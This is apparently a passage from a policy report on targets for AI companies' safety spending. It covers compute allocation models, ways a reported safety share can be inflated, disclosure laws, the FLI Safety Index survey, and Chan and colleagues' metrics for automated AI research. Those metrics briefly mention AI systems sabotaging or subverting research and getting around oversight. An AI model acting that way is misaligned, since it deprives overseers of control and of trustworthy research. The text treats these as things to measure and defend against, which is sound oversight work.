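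Bengio and colleagues describe a third of the budget for safety as "comparable to their funding for AI capabilities". If the budget contains only safety and capabilities work, a company could meet this target and still spend twice as much on capabilities as on safety. The two amounts would be equal only if another third went to something else.

It could also reach the target without slowing its capabilities research. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a company that gives 50% of its compute to capabilities research, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers. Safety then has 9% of research compute, and the company can raise this to a third in two ways:

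| | Capabilities research | Safety research | Customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 50% | 5% | 45% |
| Taken from capabilities research | 36.7% | 18.3% | 45% |
| Taken from customers | 50% | 25% | 25% |

In Gan's model, the speed of capabilities research depends on the square root of its compute, so the change in the second row would slow it by about 14%. The change in the third row would not slow it, but customers would lose almost half of their compute. People who support the target to slow progress should therefore ask for something different from people who only want more safety research.

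### The case for a third

Bengio and colleagues argue that companies are investing heavily in capabilities while only an estimated 1% to 3% of AI papers are about safety. They expect many safety problems to remain as systems become more capable, because training bigger models with more compute can't solve them. Few people have worked on these problems, so more research may well make progress. They also think that being unprepared for powerful AI would be far worse than preparing too early.

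These are good reasons to spend more, but the paper contains no calculation to support a third rather than a fifth or a half. The figure for papers is also out of date, at least for the main machine learning conferences, where the safety share had reached 8.3% by 2026.

Deriving a target properly would require knowing how much safety work the systems need and how much each extra dollar achieves, and nobody knows either. In Gan's model, taking compute from customers and spending more of it on safety early on lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14%, depending on how risky full-speed development is assumed to be. But Gan takes the risks from other people's judgements and simply sets a limit on how much service customers can lose, and a different limit would give a different amount of safety research.

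Supporters can reply that a target doesn't need to be exact to be useful. If the right share is anywhere between 15% and 50%, a company at 2% should increase its share. A round number is also easier to campaign for than a formula with unknown terms. This reply is fairly convincing for a company at 2%, but it does little to help decide whether one at 20% should go further.

A more practical objection is that companies couldn't spend the money well. Anthropic spent about \$5.55 billion on research in 2025, a partly assumed figure. A third of that is \$1.85 billion, nearly four times what philanthropists committed to AI safety that year. If safety research had the same mix of costs as the company's other research, about \$480 million would go on staff and related costs, enough for roughly 800 people at \$600,000 each. The 2025 count of the field found 40 people at Anthropic and roughly 600 technical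 staff at all organisations combined.

The obvious solution is to phase the target in. A company at 6% would take between five and six years to reach a third if it added five percentage points a year. It could spend some of the money sooner on agents and large experiments, although people would still have to choose the problems and check the results. Bengio and colleagues also suggest that governments use prizes and advance market commitments, in which a funder promises to buy a product that meets a set standard. Both pay for results, so governments would keep the money if nobody produced anything useful.

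Another objection is that companies would relabel existing work as safety research. Gan notes that chips are fairly easy to count and cloud providers can tell training from inference, but it is harder to tell safety research from capabilities research. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that governments could require companies to use a minimum percentage of their compute for safety research, which would ideally be transparent. Outsiders could then judge for themselves whether the work was safety research, though some research on weapons or security would have to stay confidential.

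Thresholds are an alternative to a fixed share. IFP's *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D* proposes setting them for dangerous kinds of automated research. If a company crossed one, policy would encourage it to shift resources to making that research safer or to spreading the use of existing AI. This avoids choosing a permanent percentage, but someone would still have to choose the thresholds.

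The scientists who made the one-third call didn't treat spending as sufficient either. In CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*, Bengio calls on developers to show that their approach is safe before they train and deploy a system, and Russell says those who can't should not build it. By that standard, a company that couldn't show this would have to stop even if it had spent half its budget on safety.

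### How a target distorts the count

A company that reports its safety share has some reason to exaggerate it. Once the company has promised to reach a certain share, managers whose bonuses or reputations depend on the number have a much stronger reason to exaggerate.

Suppose the invented company, with 1,000 researchers and 120 FTE on safety, has promised to raise safety's share of researchers to a third by the end of the year. Another 150 of its researchers work on product reliability, which means reducing outages and wrong answers. The company has never counted them as safety staff, but it now renames their group "safety and reliability". It also assigns 60 capabilities researchers to a safety manager but leaves them on the same projects. Finally, it transfers ten other capabilities researchers to the product division, which is outside the total.

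| | Safety FTE | All researchers | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 120 | 1,000 | 12% |
| After renaming the reliability group | 270 | 1,000 | 27% |
| After the 60 change managers | 330 | 1,000 | 33% |
| After the ten transfers | 330 | 990 | 33.3% |

The company can now announce that it has kept its promise, although all 1,000 people are doing the same work as before.

Some of these steps may be honest. Bengio and colleagues include robustness in their research challenges, so some reliability work may belong in the count. But it is a mistake to present a change of definition as a change of effort. The best check is to recalculate the previous year's share with the new definition. In this case, last year's figure would also have been 27% with the reliability group included, so the apparent increase came entirely from the renaming.

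Other moves need other checks:

| Move | How it misleads | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Renaming product reliability work as safety | Old work appears to be new effort | Recalculate last year's share with the new definition, and ask of a sample of projects whether the company would have done them anyway |
| Moving staff on paper | The manager changes but the work doesn't | For a random sample of the people who moved, compare their code and computing jobs before and after |
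| Moving capabilities staff out of the total | The total shrinks | Publish all transfers in and out of research, and the share of the whole workforce as well |
| Giving safety teams old chips | A count of chips or hours overstates their computing power | Adjust for speed, and compare how long safety and capabilities jobs wait to start |
| Running unnecessary experiments | Compute use rises but nobody learns more | Have an outside researcher review a sample of large jobs and the questions they were meant to answer |
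| Spending most of the budget in the last month | The annual total hides months of neglect | Report every quarter |

The last two can happen without any intention to deceive. A team that will lose its unspent budget in January has a good reason to start a large experiment in December, whether or not it is ready. A target for compute also penalises a team that finds a way to run its tests with less compute. A company could avoid this by letting safety teams carry unused compute over to the next year.

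Some staff will dislike the checks, because comparing their work before and after a transfer means reading their records. A company might limit the intrusion by having an outside reviewer read the records and report only totals. Even so, a target without checks could easily be worse than no target, because it rewards the companies with the most flexible definitions.

Companies can also drop a voluntary target. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reports that, according to an outside review, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned earlier commitments to pause development if their systems became too dangerous. OpenAI's compute pledge also failed. A promise to devote a share of resources to safety needs a stated total, a deadline for each stage and someone outside the company to say whether the company kept it.

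### What companies have to disclose

No current rule in the European Union, California or New York requires a company to reach a safety share, or even to publish one.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to setting a target for safety resources. Companies can sign it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Under its safety and security chapter, signatories' management oversees the staff, money, compute and access to information given to people who manage systemic risk, meaning large-scale harm from the most capable models. Teams that evaluate models must also have enough compute for long and repeated tests. But the code only requires resources to be appropriate to the risk and sets no minimum. A company could defend either 1% or 20% of its resources as appropriate, and outsiders would need details of its risks and its work to challenge the figure.

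California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. Chan and colleagues note that the framework must cover risks from a company's internal use of its own models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. This information is useful to anyone interested in automated research, but the law requires companies to describe how they manage the risk, not how many people or chips they use to do so. Anthropic publishes a Frontier Compliance Framework to comply with the law. The company says the framework explains how it assesses dangerous abilities, protects its models from theft and responds to safety incidents.

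New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, similarly requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents. OpenAI says in *a blueprint for a federal framework* that the two laws and a third in Illinois, SB 315, share common requirements, and it wants Congress to adopt a national version. These state rules may not last, because a draft federal bill that Anthropic shared with Congress would override significant parts of state law, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*.

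A federal law could also go further than the states have. The advocacy group ARI (2026) proposes minimum safety standards, independent checks that companies meet them, and a way for the federal government to see how far companies have automated their research. Inspectors with this access could collect the records needed to calculate a safety share, but they would have to request separate records for safety and capabilities work.

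### The Safety Index and its survey

Where the law doesn't require disclosure, outsiders can ask companies directly. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) used 37 indicators in six areas and a panel of seven outside experts to grade nine AI companies in July 2026. Anthropic came first with a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C each. None of the indicators measures the share of staff, money or compute devoted to safety. The closest one tracks whether companies publish research on extreme risks, which measures output.

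The grades are therefore a poor substitute for a count of effort, but the institute also surveyed the companies. It asked each company to list its technical safety teams and give the approximate number of full-time equivalents in each. It asked them to count each person only once, under their main team, and to distinguish immediate product safety from more fundamental research.

Five of the nine companies returned the survey. Only Z.ai gave a staff number, "10+". That number covers a team that works on product safety, such as stopping users from getting around a model's restrictions, and doesn't include fundamental safety research. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta named teams or areas of work without saying how many people they had, and no answer from Google DeepMind appears.

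Even full answers wouldn't have been enough to calculate the share of researchers working on safety, because the question didn't cover the total number of researchers. Counting people by their main team also leaves out those on other teams who contribute part-time. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it can't verify companies' claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful.

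Critics have other complaints about the Index. Axios notes that the institute has long campaigned for strong action on catastrophic risk and that several panel members share its concerns. The French company Mistral, which ranked last, objected that the method penalises companies that release their models for others to modify. Both points affect how much weight the grades deserve, but a staff count would mean the same thing regardless of who requested it.

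The most informative recent disclosure was voluntary. In September 2026, Anthropic published figures of 6% and 12% for safety's share of its research compute. Within days, Scripps News' *AI is now building its own successor* reported these as 6% to 12% of the company's "computing resources", dedicated to "safety monitoring". "Computing resources" seems to include the compute that serves customers, which would make the total much larger, and monitoring is only one part of safety. The article also leaves out that the figures describe a single week. A short table next to the original numbers might have prevented all three errors.

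### Fourteen measures of automated research

The fullest published plan for collecting such data is the March 2026 paper by Chan and colleagues. It sets out to measure how far AI has automated AI research, how this affects the pace of progress, and whether people can still oversee the work. Its 14 metrics come from four kinds of source:

| Source | Metrics |
|---|---|
| Experiments | AI's performance on research tasks; the same tasks done by people, by AI and by both together; how often oversight catches an AI system told to sabotage research; tests for misaligned behaviour; yearly savings in the compute needed for a given performance |
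| Surveys | How much staff say AI helps them; AI's part in high-stakes decisions |
| Daily operations | How researchers spend their time; defects in work done by AI; incidents in which AI tried to subvert research |
| Company records | Number of researchers and differences in their performance; how compute is divided; the capital share; which actions AI may take without approval |

Chan and colleagues recommend three measures for comparing safety with capabilities: AI's performance on research tasks, the comparison of AI with people, and the staff survey. A company could test whether its agents are improving faster at capabilities tasks, such as speeding up training, than at safety tasks, such as interpretability. Chan and colleagues point out that most existing tests cover software engineering, so someone would first have to write more tests for safety research. The company could also ask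 its safety and pre-training teams how much time AI saves them.

They separately list compute savings and the number of researchers among the metrics for overall progress and for safety relative to capabilities. As described, neither helps much in comparing safety with capabilities, because compute savings measure progress in AI generally and the entry on researchers is about whether AI tools widen the gap between the best researchers and others. Researcher numbers become more useful if a company splits them by team.

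Chan and colleagues list the division of compute only as a sign of automation, because a company that hands more research to agents will use more compute to run them. Adding a safety tag to each job would show how much compute safety work received, but not whether that work made any model safer.

The paper also rates how easy each metric is to collect and how sensitive the information is:

| Metric | Ease of collection | Sensitivity |
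|---|---|---|
| AI's performance on research tasks | High | Low |
| Comparison with people | Moderate | Low to moderate |
| Staff survey | High | Low |
| Number and performance of researchers | Moderate to high | Moderate to high |
| Division of compute | Moderate to high | High |
| Capital share | High | Moderate |

The three metrics recommended for comparing safety with capabilities are the least sensitive in the table, while the counts of people and compute are among the most sensitive. A company that refuses to say how many chips its safety teams use therefore has a weaker reason for not publishing a staff survey by team. Staff counts may also be less sensitive than their rating suggests, because that rating covers salaries and performance as well as headcount.

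Chan and colleagues recommend that companies track how far automation has gone, whether it speeds up safety as much as capabilities, and how it affects oversight. For oversight, they suggest starting with AI's part in major decisions, researchers' use of time, and lists of what AI may do without approval. They recommend that governments set up confidential reporting, which could begin with decisions, subversion incidents, compute and the capital share. Governments could publish only industry-wide totals, which would protect companies' secrets but hide the differences between companies. Third parties such as non-profits should estimate staff and compute from public sources, write time-tracking software, and design surveys that several companies can use.

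Chan and colleagues warn that companies might understate how much they have automated because they fear government intervention. Companies reporting a safety share would be tempted to overstate it. In both cases, outside groups can corroborate the figures, or the company can hire an independent organisation to collect them by a standard method. Chan and colleagues also note that many of the metrics record automation only after it has happened, so a worrying trend may appear too late to do much about it.

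### A report that an outsider could check

A useful safety report can be short. The example below is for the invented company with 50 safety researchers, 950 capabilities researchers and 10,000 agents. The other figures are also made up.

| Line | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Boundary | Alignment, interpretability, and new tests for dangerous abilities. Excludes product reliability. Routine monitoring is listed separately: 12 FTE |
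| Total | All research staff, research spending and research compute. Excludes service to customers |
| Period | January to December 2026, with quarterly figures attached |
| People | 50 of 1,000 FTE (5%) |
| Money | \$26 million of \$1 billion spent (2.6%) |
| Compute | 1% of compute for experiments, adjusted for chip speed. Shared training runs listed separately |
| Agents | 200 of 10,000 running at once, on average (2%). Models, prices and waiting time attached |
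| Uncertainty | 41 to 57 FTE, from a check of sampled records |
| Changes | No change of definition since 2025. Last year: 48 of 900 FTE (5.3%) |
| Auditor | Name, who paid, which records they saw, and whether they can publish without approval |

A safety report should cover the whole company, because a report on a single model can leave out failed experiments and work that several models share. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) similarly proposes measuring the size of an AI project by counting all the cost and compute that went into the final system. A safety report should also include research that never led to a system.

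The uncertainty line usually needs more work than it gets. Suppose an auditor draws 100 random weeks from the safety researchers' records and finds that 10 were spent on product work. Allowing for sampling error, the true proportion is probably between 6% and 17%, which would reduce the 50 safety FTE to between 41 and 47. The auditor also has to sample the capabilities staff, because a small error there can matter just as much. If the 950 capabilities researchers spend an average of 1% of their time on safety, they add 9.5 FTE, which would raise the upper end to about 57.

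Companies can publish the percentages without revealing how many chips they own, as Anthropic did with its 6%. But the auditor needs to see the amounts behind the percentages, along with the staff list, job records and project descriptions. Bengio and colleagues want regulators to require on-site access for external auditors from the start of a model's development. They proposed this for assessing dangerous abilities, but an auditor with that access could also check a staff list. Anthropic has said it plans to give outside evaluators access to its internal systems similar to what its own risk teams have.

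The report should also describe the auditor's independence, because most auditors have some tie to the company. In the Future of Life Institute survey, Google DeepMind said that it pays outside evaluators but never makes the payment depend on their conclusions. OpenAI said that it gives evaluators free use of its models for testing, and that they need its approval to publish results of pre-release tests. Evaluations done under either practice can still be useful, and companies in other industries also pay their auditors. But if the company can remove a number before publication, the report should state whether it did.
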